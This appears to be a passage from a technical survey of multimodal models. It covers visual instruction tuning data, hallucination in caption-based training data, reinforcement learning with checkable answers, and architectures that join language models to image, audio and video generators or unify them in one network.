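The original LLaVA was good at conversation but poor at tests that expect a single word, and it tended to say yes to any yes-or-no question. InstructBLIP, a rival trained on many short-answer datasets, tended to answer too briefly. When asked whether a picture was unusual and to explain in detail, it answered "yes". Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, traced this partly to training prompts that did not specify the kind of answer wanted. They added a sentence to each short-answer question, asking for a single word or phrase, so that the model could learn from short answers without answering every question briefly.

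They made the changes one after another, measuring each time on GQA (short answers), MME (yes-or-no questions) and MM-Vet (open-ended answers that GPT-4 grades).

| Change, added to those above it | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| VQA-v2, a short-answer dataset | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Sentence specifying the answer format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
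| Two-layer projector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about regions of an image | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
| 336-pixel images | 51.4 | 1450.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations with ChatGPT | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

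VQA-v2 and the format sentence account for 71% of the total rise on MME, and the new projector for only 4%. On MM-Vet, nearly half of the rise came from the larger language model. The GQA score jumped because the model was trained on that dataset, so the gain is not evidence of better vision in general. The order of the changes also affects how much each one seems to contribute.

The final mixture had 665,000 examples, about a quarter of which (158,000) came from GPT-4. Training on a random half of the mixture still gave more than 98% of the full performance. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.3 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, against 54.5 for an 80-billion-parameter model in the style of Flamingo. Some skills carried over between kinds of data. For example, the model could answer questions in Chinese about images, although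 all its image examples were in English, probably because the ChatGPT conversations were in many languages.

### Better teachers

An obvious next step was to give the teacher model the image itself. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write 220,000 conversations and descriptions from 110,000 COCO photographs and their bounding boxes. They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the new conversations in place of the caption-based examples. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet and from 70.7 to 76.7 on LLaVA's second test. It fell from 71.6 to 69.0 on ScienceQA and from 53.6 to 51.4 on questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

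A model trained on a proprietary model's outputs learns to imitate that model, a practice called distillation, which teaches researchers little about how to build a good model from scratch. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, therefore collected their data without using any other vision-language model. They asked people to describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, because people who type tend to mention only a few obvious things and can paste in a chatbot's answer. A text-only language model then cleaned up the transcripts. The final dataset has 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO.

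An annotator wrote a question about an image, and a text-only language model answered it from a machine-written caption and any text that software had found in the image. The annotator, who could see the image, then accepted the answer or sent it back with an explanation of what was wrong. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs. Annotators also marked 2.3 million points on objects, and Molmo learned to count by pointing at each object in turn, which raised its accuracy on a counting test from 80.2% to 86.3%.

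The largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 81.2 on 11 benchmarks, against 78.5 for GPT-4o. It came second in a comparison by about 870 human raters, just behind GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but Deitke and colleagues' experiments with the data are still informative. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the spoken captions lowered the benchmark average from 76.9 to 74.9. Replacing them with GPT-4o's captions of the same images raised it to 77.5, so the human captions were about as good as distillation, but no better. Training on academic datasets alone lowered the average only to 72.5, but human raters preferred that model's answers in just 17% of comparisons with the standard one. *Molmo2* (2026) extends the approach to video. It scored 38.4 on pointing at things in videos, against 20.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

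### Do answers written from captions teach a model to guess?

A teacher model that can't see the image will sometimes describe it wrongly, and the student is then trained to repeat the error. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used automatic checkers to estimate how often this happens in LLaVA's data. The checkers flagged 28.1% of sentences for mentioning an object that was not in the image, 36.0% for a wrong relation and 33.7% for a wrong attribute. The paper's overall figure of 32.6% is the average of these three. The checkers also make mistakes, so the true rates may well be lower.

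A manual check of similar data found fewer problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SVIT*, also used text-only GPT-4, but gave it much more information about each image, including an average of 42 region descriptions. They checked 20 images and the examples written about them, and judged that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer. Some of the errors came from the human annotators, one of whom had counted three men where there were two.

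Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the errors matter. They asked several vision-language models questions about each claim in the data and removed the claims that the replies did not support. They then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model, separately on the original and cleaned data. Cleaning the data reduced the share of its sentences that mentioned an absent object from 35.0% to 19.6%. In a second model, the share fell from 32.6% to 22.2%.

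Copied errors are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' models learned from a teacher model that could process images, which should have made them more reliable if copying were the only cause. They did slightly worse than LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in the picture (84.0 against 85.9 for the smaller model, 85.3 against 85.9 for the larger). In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe its own training images again and collected 12,000 descriptions that mentioned objects missing from the image. Retraining only the output layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into words, greatly reduced such errors. That layer seems to favour words that often occur together, such as "laptop" when there is a remote control in the picture.

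Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for LLaVA-1.5 that fits much of this evidence. They found that the model invented far fewer details when given larger images. They concluded that it can tolerate a few errors in its training data, but learns to invent details when many answers describe things too small for it to see, because it can lower the loss on those words only by guessing them from context. Their POPE scores support this only weakly, since they rose by half a point or less with the larger images. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) has stronger evidence that vision matters. Degrading the image features of LLaVA-1.5 lowered its POPE accuracy every time, and a better image encoder raised it.

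A correct answer can still be a bad training example if it goes beyond what the student model can see. GPT-4V's descriptions and Molmo's long captions carry this risk as much as caption-based data does. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters by adapting detailed captions to what each model already knew and could see. The models invented less, and their descriptions stayed detailed. Training data can also teach a model to say that something is missing. *THRONE* (2024) describes a version of LLaVA's data in which each answer begins with a list of objects, some marked as absent. Most of the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. Training on this data reduced invention in free-form answers but left POPE scores about the same.

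### Large mixtures and reinforcement learning

Open instruction data has since grown more than a hundredfold. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined over 200 public sources into 24 million samples with 17 million images. Models trained on it scored 11% to 38% higher, on average over 11 benchmarks, than models trained on three earlier open collections. The researchers also had other models rate every question and answer for quality and for how much the answer depended on the image. Charts and mathematics were rated less dependent on the image than captions. Filtering the data by these ratings did not help, and the full, varied dataset gave the best results.

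LLaVA's data is now a small part of much larger instruction datasets. *LoopVL* (2026) uses 16.8 billion tokens of instruction data, 3% of which come from the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. Text-only data, which protects a model's language skills, makes up about 40% of the instruction data in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

The bigger change is that reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from a score, now follows supervised tuning. *MMVistaReason* (2026) describes this shift in open recipes, which previously relied on supervised tuning on machine-written instructions. An early example, LLaVA-RLHF, used human preferences to discourage invented details. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), it beat other models by 60% on a benchmark that penalises such details. More recent systems mostly use questions with known answers,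 so a program can check the model's responses.

Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give a full public recipe. The model writes several responses to the same question, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A reward function compares only the final answer with the correct one. Each response then gets an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one response out of four is right, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the others, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the first more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage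 is zero and the question teaches nothing.

Unlike the instruction-tuning loss, rewarding correct answers does not force the model to reproduce someone else's description, including details it can't see. A lucky guess can still be rewarded, so Sarch and colleagues left out datasets of yes-or-no questions. They began with over 250 datasets and kept 59, from which they took 600,000 questions split equally among six categories, such as charts, science, and finding and counting objects. The reward function checks answers differently depending on the type of question.

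The recipe raised the average score of five already instruction-tuned models over 30 benchmarks by 2.9 to 5.4 points. Training on a single category of task did not carry over reliably to the others. Training on science questions, for example, led the model to backtrack in its reasoning, while training on finding objects led it to search the image more directly. Sarch and colleagues also had to include open-ended requests in the training to keep the model good at ordinary conversation.

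Most surprisingly, reinforcement learning alone raised the average score of a pretrained-only, 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by 12.9 points to 73.0. The same recipe reached 74.4 when it started from the instruction-tuned version. So a strong pretrained model may need very little supervised instruction tuning for questions with checkable answers.

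## How can a language model call on separate generators for images, audio and video?

Vision-language models such as LLaVA answer only in text. The easiest way to add image, audio or video output is to reuse existing generators. Most of these are diffusion models, which receive the user's request as one or more vectors, called the condition. Any network that produces suitable vectors can therefore control the generator.

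### Replacing the prompt's embedding

In a text-to-image diffusion model, the noise-predicting network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ takes the noisy image $x_t$, the timestep $t$ and a condition $c$. A text encoder normally computes $c$ from the prompt, and the network has no other access to the prompt. If a recording of a bark gave nearly the same $c$ as the words "a dog barking", the generator would make nearly the same picture.

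Girdhar and colleagues connected ImageBind to a reimplementation of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, by replacing the generator's prompt embeddings with ImageBind's audio embeddings. The generator made plausible pictures from various sounds without retraining. The swap works because ImageBind aligns its audio encoder with a frozen CLIP space, and DALL-E 2 generates images from CLIP embeddings. A generator built around an unrelated text encoder would need a trained layer to translate between the two spaces.

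The evidence is a few example pictures, with no score. The method also discards much of the sound. ImageBind reduces two seconds of audio to one vector and is trained only to match the clip with the right video frame, so details such as the rhythm of the barking are probably lost. A modality gap between audio and text embeddings may also give the generator conditioning inputs unlike those it was trained on.

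### CoDi

A system that generates a video and its soundtrack separately from the same prompt cannot match them, so a dog may be heard barking while its mouth is shut. *Any-to-Any Generation via Composable Diffusion* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with CoDi, which joins four diffusion models, one each for text, images, video and audio.

The text and image encoders come from CLIP and stay frozen, while the audio and video encoders are trained to match text, so all four kinds of prompt share one embedding space. A mixed prompt is represented as a weighted average of its parts' embeddings.

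For the outputs, they added cross-attention layers through which each diffusion model can use what another is producing. If $z^A_t$ is the noisy video at step $t$ and $z^B_t$ the equally noisy sound, the video model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{A}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}\big(z^{A}_t,\,V_B(z^{B}_t),\,t,\,C(y)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

$C(y)$ is the embedding of the prompt, and $V_B$ is a small encoder that maps the unfinished sound into a space that all the modalities share. At this stage, Tang and colleagues trained only the new layers and these small encoders. They used three of the six possible pairs of the four modalities: text with images, text with audio, and audio with video. Because contrastive learning aligns the outputs of the small encoders, CoDi can also generate an image and a sound together, even though it never trained on that pair.

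To measure the benefit, they embedded two outputs with CoDi's own prompt encoders and computed the cosine similarity. For video and audio made from a text prompt, the similarity rose from 0.240 with separate generation to 0.255 with joint generation. The gains were consistent but small, between 0.005 and 0.017 across all the combinations they tried. The measure compares overall content, so it can't show whether the bark comes at the right moment. Combining prompts didn't always help, as images made from text and audio together were slightly worse than images made from text alone.

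### Text as the channel

In systems such as Visual-ChatGPT and HuggingGPT, a large language model interprets the conversation and then writes an instruction for a separate generator, whereas CoDi has no large language model to interpret a conversation. Connecting a language model to a generator through written instructions requires no training, but the text has to include everything the generator needs.

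*The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) measured the loss by having a vision-language model describe pictures and a generator redraw them from the descriptions. Of 150 redrawn pictures, 99.3% were perceptually degraded and 91.5% had lost structural information. The test covered only one system. Two pictures that fit the same description will nearly always differ, so the percentages show that loss is normal but not how serious it is.

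### NExT-GPT

*NExT-GPT* (Wu, Fei and colleagues, 2023) replaces the written instruction with vectors from inside the language model. The system accepts and produces text, images, video and audio, and consists almost entirely of existing, frozen parts.

| Part | Parameters | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, which encodes the inputs | 1.2 billion | no |
| Input projection | 28 million | yes |
| Vicuna, the language model | 7 billion | no |
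| LoRA additions to Vicuna | 33 million | yes |
| Output projections for image, audio and video | 31, 31 and 32 million | yes |
| Stable Diffusion, AudioLDM and Zeroscope, which generate images, audio and video | 1.3, 0.98 and 1.8 billion | no |

The trained parts total 155 million parameters out of 12.4 billion, or about 1%.

The language model's vocabulary gains special signal tokens: five for images, nine for audio and 25 for video. Suppose a user complains of a bad mood and asks for something cheerful. The language model, Vicuna, writes a reply and adds the video tokens if a video suits the request. An output projection, which is a small transformer, converts the model's internal vectors at those tokens into a conditioning input for the video generator, Zeroscope, which produces a video of a puppy. If the reply contains no signal tokens, none of the generators run.

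Wu and colleagues trained the output side on captioned images, video and audio, with the caption as the language model's input. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(s)+\big\|P(h)-E(y)\big\|_2+\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,P(h))\big\|^2 .$$

The first part trains the language model to produce the signal tokens $s$. In the second, $h$ is the vectors at those tokens, $P$ is the output projection, and $E(y)$ is the output of the generator's own text encoder for the caption $y$. The third is the usual denoising loss, conditioned on $P(h)$. The second part speeds up training, but it also pushes the signal tokens to carry information that a written caption could have supplied.

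The researchers then tuned the whole system on instructions. Existing datasets mostly had text answers, so they built a set of 5,000 dialogues, each with three to seven exchanges that switch between modalities. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, and the researchers added images, audio and video from sources such as YouTube or from image generators, then checked the results by hand.

The table compares NExT-GPT with CoDi and the separate generators. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and FAD does the same for audio, so lower is better for both. CLIPSIM measures how well a video matches its prompt, so higher is better.

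| Measure | Generator alone | CoDi | NExT-GPT, zero-shot | NExT-GPT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (FID) | 11.21 | 11.26 | 11.18 | 10.07 |
| Audio (FAD) | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| Video (CLIPSIM) | – | 28.90 | 30.96 | 31.97 |

Without fine-tuning, the images are almost exactly as good as Stable Diffusion's own, which suggests that image quality comes from the generator. The language model contributes by choosing what to draw. Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 complex instructions, written by GPT-4, from which a system had to infer the right picture. Five volunteers rated NExT-GPT above Visual-ChatGPT, HuggingGPT and a version of NExT-GPT that passed captions to the generator. The comparison with the caption version is the best evidence for the vector channel, though the study is small and covers only text and images.

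### MetaQuery and BLIP3-o

*Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (Pan, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) simplified the connection further. BLIP-2 had used learned queries to bring an image into a language model, and the new method uses them to extract the condition for a diffusion model. It places 256 learned query vectors after the user's prompt in a frozen vision-language model, which processes them like any other tokens. A 24-layer connector then turns their outputs into the condition. Training uses only the denoising loss, on 25 million captioned images, with no signal tokens to predict or caption embeddings to imitate.

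Many image generators are conditioned on a language model's embeddings of the prompt's own words. For a prompt like "the national flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located", those embeddings mostly describe the question, whereas the queries can hold the answer because they come after the prompt. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same 3-billion-parameter model. Both scored 0.78 on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear with the right number, colour and position. On WISE, whose prompts require outside knowledge, the queries scored 0.55 and the word embeddings 0.48.

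Freezing the language model lowered benchmark scores only slightly. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the GenEval score was 0.61 whether the model was frozen or trained along with the diffusion model. On DPG-Bench, which tests long, detailed prompts, the score was 76.7 with the model frozen and 79.4 with it trained. A frozen model also keeps all its ability to answer questions about images. The generator can be replaced too, as Pan and colleagues connected both Stable Diffusion and a newer model, Sana.

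*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of queries but trains a diffusion transformer to generate 64 CLIP vectors, which a second diffusion model turns into a picture. Most image generators instead work in the compressed space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is designed to reconstruct pixels accurately. Generating CLIP vectors produced images that matched the prompt better than using the VAE did, but with a worse FID.

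They also tried predicting the CLIP vectors directly by minimising the squared error. Many pictures fit the same prompt, and the squared error is lowest at the average of their vectors, so the model gave almost the same picture every time. Flow matching, which starts from random noise, restored the variety.

The largest BLIP3-o keeps a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL frozen and trains 1.4 billion other parameters. It scores 0.62 on WISE, against 0.55 for MetaQuery and 0.35 for Janus-Pro, a single network that generates image tokens. Janus-Pro did better on DPG-Bench (84.2 against 81.6), but people who compared images from about 1,000 of that benchmark's prompts preferred BLIP3-o for both visual quality and agreement with the prompt. The BLIP3-o paper also warns against relying on FID, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored about 30 and MetaQuery scored 6, although GPT-4o was among the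 best image generators at the time.

### Where detail disappears

Queries work well when the prompt is a sentence. Editing is harder because the system has to reproduce most of an existing picture exactly. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *UniLiP*, attribute this difficulty to the fixed number of queries. A vision-language model may use several hundred tokens for one large picture and twice as many for two, but MetaQuery uses 256 queries in either case. Pan and colleagues saw the same limit in their own experiments, where adding queries kept improving image reconstruction and the handling of long prompts.

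An image encoder built to recognise content loses some detail before the queries can extract it. UniLIP's developers trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from the features of a frozen CLIP-style encoder, but the results were blurry. When they retrained the encoder as well, with a penalty for drifting from its original features, the squared pixel error fell to about a seventh of its previous value. The MMBench score stayed at 72.6, so an encoder can keep fine detail without getting worse at understanding.

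Keeping a subject's identity is a milder version of the same problem. The DreamBench test measures this by comparing the features of new pictures of a particular subject, such as someone's dog, with those of real photographs. A small MetaQuery model tuned on 2.4 million pairs of related web images scored 0.737, compared with 0.694 for an earlier system built for the task and 0.774 for real photographs. This is a good result, but such features capture general appearance and could miss a changed marking or a misspelt label.

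Learned queries can also fail by copying too much. *WeMMU* (2025) reports that the queries became "rigid" after training on text-to-image generation and image reconstruction. When asked to make the flowers in a picture pale yellow, the system reproduced the original instead.

Knowledge can also be lost between the language model and the generator. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) altered facts stored in the language models of three systems that generate images with a diffusion transformer. A small internal change is enough to alter a written answer, but it affects the image only if it is preserved when the language model's output is converted into the condition for the diffusion transformer. Whether it is preserved depends on how each system does this conversion.

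### A wider channel

Most of the remedies give the generator a second input. UniLIP, for example, passes it the language model's internal vectors for the whole prompt and reference image, along with 256 queries. The table compares UniLIP with other joined systems and with single networks. GPT-4o grades the edits in ImgEdit. The GenEval scores for MetaQuery, UniWorld-V1, OmniGen2 and BAGEL come from prompts that a language model had rewritten. Most of the figures come from *Tuna* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

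| System | Design | GenEval | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQuery | joined | 0.80 | – |
| BLIP3-o | joined | 0.84 | – |
| UniWorld-V1 | joined | 0.84 | 3.26 |
| OmniGen2 | joined | 0.86 | 3.44 |
| UniLIP | joined | 0.90 | 3.94 |
| BAGEL | single network | 0.88 | 3.20 |
| Tuna | single network | 0.90 | 4.31 |

Systems that join a language model to a separate generator are close to single networks at generating images from text. The best single network leads at editing, but UniLIP, a joined system, is well ahead of BAGEL, a single network. The quality of the channel between the language model and the generator therefore seems to matter as much as whether the system is one network or two.

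Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) address layout in *Exploring MLLM-Diffusion Information Transfer with MetaCanvas*. A list of queries has no positions in the picture, so they arrange learned tokens in a grid and add the language model's output for each token to the matching patch of the noisy image. The added signal starts at zero, as with Flamingo's gates. This design learned faster than the alternatives they tried and scored higher on GenEval. The generator also receives reference images directly through a VAE encoder, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the language model. For video, the grid covers only a few key frames, and the system interpolates the rest.

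*MMCORE* (2026) uses learned queries to convey the overall content and variable-length text embeddings to convey the exact wording. It also trains the whole language model instead of freezing it, which improved both generation and editing without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. But this loses part of the advantage of joining existing models, because developers must train the language model on understanding and generation data together.

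## How can one network both read and produce several modalities?

Joining a language model to a separate generator leaves a narrow channel between them, where fine detail tends to get lost. A single network avoids this by putting the words of a conversation and the pieces of a picture in one sequence, so every layer can relate them. This is difficult because text and images are different kinds of data. Text is a string of symbols from a fixed list, so a network can give each possible next symbol a probability. An image embedding is a point in a continuous space, with no fixed list of options.

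Some developers turn images into symbols, and others give the network a second loss for images. They also have to decide whether the network should use the same image representation for reading and drawing.

### Images as words

AnyGPT, Chameleon, Emu3 and Emu3.5 turn images into discrete visual tokens with a tokeniser, which combines an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. In the standard method, the tokeniser finds the codebook entry $e_j$ nearest to each vector $z$ from the encoder and keeps only its number:

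$$k=\arg\min_j\|z-e_j\|.$$

Suppose the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 0.25, so the tokeniser stores 1, the index of the nearest codebook vector. The decoder receives (1, 0), and the difference from the original vector is lost.

The image tokens then extend the language model's vocabulary. Emu3.5 has 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens, and at every position it assigns a probability to each of the 282,926. The usual next-token loss applies to both kinds, so training on a caption followed by its image teaches the model to generate images, and the reverse order teaches it to describe them.

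AnyGPT, with 7 billion parameters, does this for audio too. It links the other modalities through text, which *MODUS* points out is a drawback for something like a depth map, because no sentence can preserve its exact layout.

Emu3.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, learned mostly from video. According to *Emu3.5* (2025), the developers took a key frame about every four seconds from 63 million internet videos and placed the frames in order among the words of the transcripts. Predicting the next token therefore includes predicting what the next scene looks like. The pretraining data totaled about 13 trillion tokens.

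### What the codebook loses

An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 bytes, or 786 kilobytes. Chameleon's and Emu3.5's tokenisers shrink each side 16-fold, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. Chameleon's codebook has 8,192 = $2^{13}$ entries, so each token takes 13 bits. The whole image then takes 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, 1/473 of its original size. Emu3.5's codebook has 16 times as many entries, which adds only four bits per token and brings the total to 2.2 kilobytes.

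This compression damages text in images most. *Emu3.5* measures how much of the text in an image software can still recognise after a tokeniser has encoded and rebuilt the image. The figure was 11.6% for Chameleon's tokeniser and 41.5% for Emu3.5's, and for small text it was 0.6% and 13.0%. Emu3.5's larger codebook is only one possible reason, because its tokeniser is also a big network, with 455 million parameters, and its developers trained it on many images that contain writing. Faces hardly improved, with a similarity to the original of 0.21 for Chameleon's tokeniser and 0.22 for Emu3.5's.

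Emu3.5 also has an optional diffusion decoder, which turns the same discrete tokens into a picture with twice the resolution. It raised text recognition from 41.5% to 51.1%, so the ordinary decoder was evidently losing some of the information in the tokens.

### Keeping Chameleon stable

Chameleon, which has up to 34 billion parameters, was hard to train. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) used its recipe to train smaller models for comparison. They list four changes that the recipe makes to the standard Llama design to keep training stable: query-key normalisation, a different placement of other normalisation steps, a penalty on the denominator of the softmax, and a lower learning rate. Without these changes, training became unstable in their preliminary experiments.

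Query-key normalisation rescales the queries and keys before the attention layer takes their dot products. Without it, the vectors can grow during training, and if queries and keys both double in length, the attention scores quadruple. The softmax then puts nearly all its weight on one position, and small changes in the input can make the output jump suddenly. The penalty on the softmax denominator prevents similar growth in the scores the network uses to predict the next token. Because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, they can all rise together without changing the prediction, until they become too large to compute with reliably. Emu3.5 also uses query-key normalisation.

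Zhou and colleagues trained 0.76-billion-parameter models and averaged their accuracy over a set of text-only tests. A plain Llama-style model scored 53.7. Chameleon's stability changes lowered the score to 51.9, and adding image tokens lowered it further, to 48.9. One possible reason is that text and image tokens compete for probability in the same softmax.

### A second loss for images

Transfusion, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, represents images as continuous vectors. A VAE reduces a 256 × 256-pixel image to a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers at each point, and a small input layer merges each 2 × 2 block into one vector. The image therefore takes up 256 places in the sequence, between a start marker and an end marker. The VAE discards some detail, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that this integrates the modalities with no information loss is slightly too strong, but the method loses much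 less than rounding to codebook entries would.

One transformer processes the whole sequence, and its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in T}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2.$$

The first part is the usual next-token loss over the text positions $T$, and the second is the usual diffusion loss, with everything earlier in the sequence as the condition $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 5 after preliminary experiments and did not tune it further.

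Text and images also need different attention rules, because a language model must predict each token only from earlier ones, while a diffusion model refines all the patches together. In Transfusion, every position can attend to everything before it, and an image patch can also attend to later patches of the same image. The table shows this for the word "dog", a three-patch image and the word "runs".

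| Position | "dog" | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | "runs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" can attend to | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Patch 1 can attend to | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patch 2 can attend to | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patch 3 can attend to | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "runs" can attend to | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under an ordinary language-model mask, patch 1 could not attend to patches 2 and 3, so the model would have to remove noise from the top of a picture without information about the patches below. The new mask, which removes this restriction, improved FID (lower is better) from 61.3 to 20.3 when the input and output layers were linear. When a small convolutional network replaced those layers, the mask made almost no difference (16.8 against 16.7), because that network already passes information between patches.

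The model writes text one token at a time. When it produces the marker that opens an image, the software adds 256 vectors of pure noise to the sequence, and the model removes the noise over 250 steps. The software then adds the closing marker, and the model returns to writing text.

Training one network on both tasks can interfere with captioning, because the diffusion loss needs noisy images. When an image comes before its caption, the model may have to describe a picture it can barely make out. Limiting the noise to half the usual range for those examples raised the captioning score of a 0.76-billion-parameter model from 25.4 to 29.4 and hardly changed anything else.

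Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with Chameleon's method in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They trained both kinds of model at several sizes on the same data, with tokenisers that differed only in the codebook. At 7 billion parameters, Transfusion's FID was 16.8 and the Chameleon-style model's was 29.6. They estimated that Transfusion needed about 3% of the computation to match the other model's FID, 22% to match its captioning, and 50% to 60% to match its performance on text.

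Later models use the same scheme with flow matching. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025), in *Show-o2*, train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for text, images and video with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}},\qquad \alpha=0.2.$$

This weights the image loss five times as heavily as the text loss, as Transfusion does, though the two models' image losses are on different scales. To limit forgetting without a large collection of text, Xie and colleagues first trained only the new parts, then the whole model on a smaller set of good examples. They also reused the small model's image-producing part in the large one.

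### One network, two sets of weights

A single set of weights has to serve two losses that may conflict. ByteDance's BAGEL, from May 2025, avoids part of the conflict by dividing the weights between two experts. It has 14 billion parameters, and each token uses 7 billion of them. According to *MODUS*, which builds on BAGEL, each token passes through the weights of one expert, but all the tokens attend to one another in a shared sequence. A generated picture can therefore depend on every word of the conversation. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BAGEL, trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text, images, video and web pages, acquired skills such as predicting future video frames and navigating through a scene.

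*SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a model whose smaller version has 8.2 billion parameters for understanding and another 8.2 billion for generation, with no weights in common. Noisy image tokens can attend to clean text and images, but clean tokens can't attend to noisy ones, so an unfinished picture can't affect how the model reads its input. Its developers call the model unified, and it does train as one system, but the two halves share only their attention. That makes it closer to a language model joined to a generator than the word "unified" suggests. The main difference is that its halves exchange information at every layer.

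### The cost of one token at a time

Emu3.5 represents a 1,024-pixel square image as 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Predicting them one at a time took 512 seconds in a basic setup, or eight tokens per second, and 120 seconds with optimised software. Although Emu3 has only 8 billion parameters to Emu3.5's 34 billion, it took 260 seconds to generate a smaller, 720-pixel image, because its tokeniser uses four times as many tokens for the same picture.

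Emu3.5's developers therefore converted the finished model to predict image tokens in parallel, a method they call discrete diffusion adaptation. The model starts with a full grid of random tokens and corrects the whole grid over several steps. In training, each image appears twice in the sequence, once clean and once with noise. Noisy tokens attend to the clean tokens before the image and to one another, while text works as before. The conversion needed only a few billion more training tokens.

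| Emu3.5, 1,024-pixel image | One token at a time | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Time, basic setup | 512 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time, optimised software | 120 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GenEval | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DPG-Bench | 88.26 | 87.46 |
| Editing (GEdit-Bench) | 7.59 | 7.56 |

The paper reports a speed-up of about 20 times, which is right for the basic setup but falls to 12 times with optimised software on both sides. Quality drops slightly. Parallel generation has made the discrete-token model similar to Transfusion, since both now generate text in sequence and refine an image as a whole.

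Other methods predict tokens in groups. Zhao and colleagues describe one that combines neighbouring tokens into larger patches and another that produces a whole row of an image, or a whole video frame, at each step.

A third way to save time is to use fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues merged larger blocks of the grid so that each image took up only 16 places in the sequence instead of 256. With the convolutional layers, image quality stayed about the same (an FID of 16.1 against 16.7), but accuracy on text tests fell from 51.9 to 49.2. They suggest that the transformer has to devote more of its capacity to images when each vector represents so much of the image.

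### One view of an image or two

Chameleon and Transfusion use the same representation for reading and producing images, although reading an image relies on meaning and producing one relies on fine detail. DeepSeek's Janus, from October 2024, uses one encoder for reading images and a separate tokeniser for producing them.

*Janus* (2024) compares the model with Show-o, the best earlier unified model of similar size, which uses a single representation. Janus scored 59.1 on GQA against Show-o's 48.7, and 61% on GenEval against 53%. The developers credit the separate encoders, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the encoders contributed. Janus-Pro kept the design and enlarged the language model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Janus-Pro* (January 2025) reports that the losses for both tasks fell much faster with the larger model, and that the GenEval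 score rose from 73% to 80%.

Meta's Tuna, from December 2025, returns to a single representation. Liu and colleagues argue that two encoders produce mismatched formats for the same picture. SigLIP, a common encoder for reading images, shrinks each side of an image 16-fold and outputs 1,152 numbers per location. A typical video VAE shrinks each side eightfold, outputs 16 numbers per location, and merges every four frames into one. The network has to reconcile these formats, and models with two encoders often add a second set of weights to do so.

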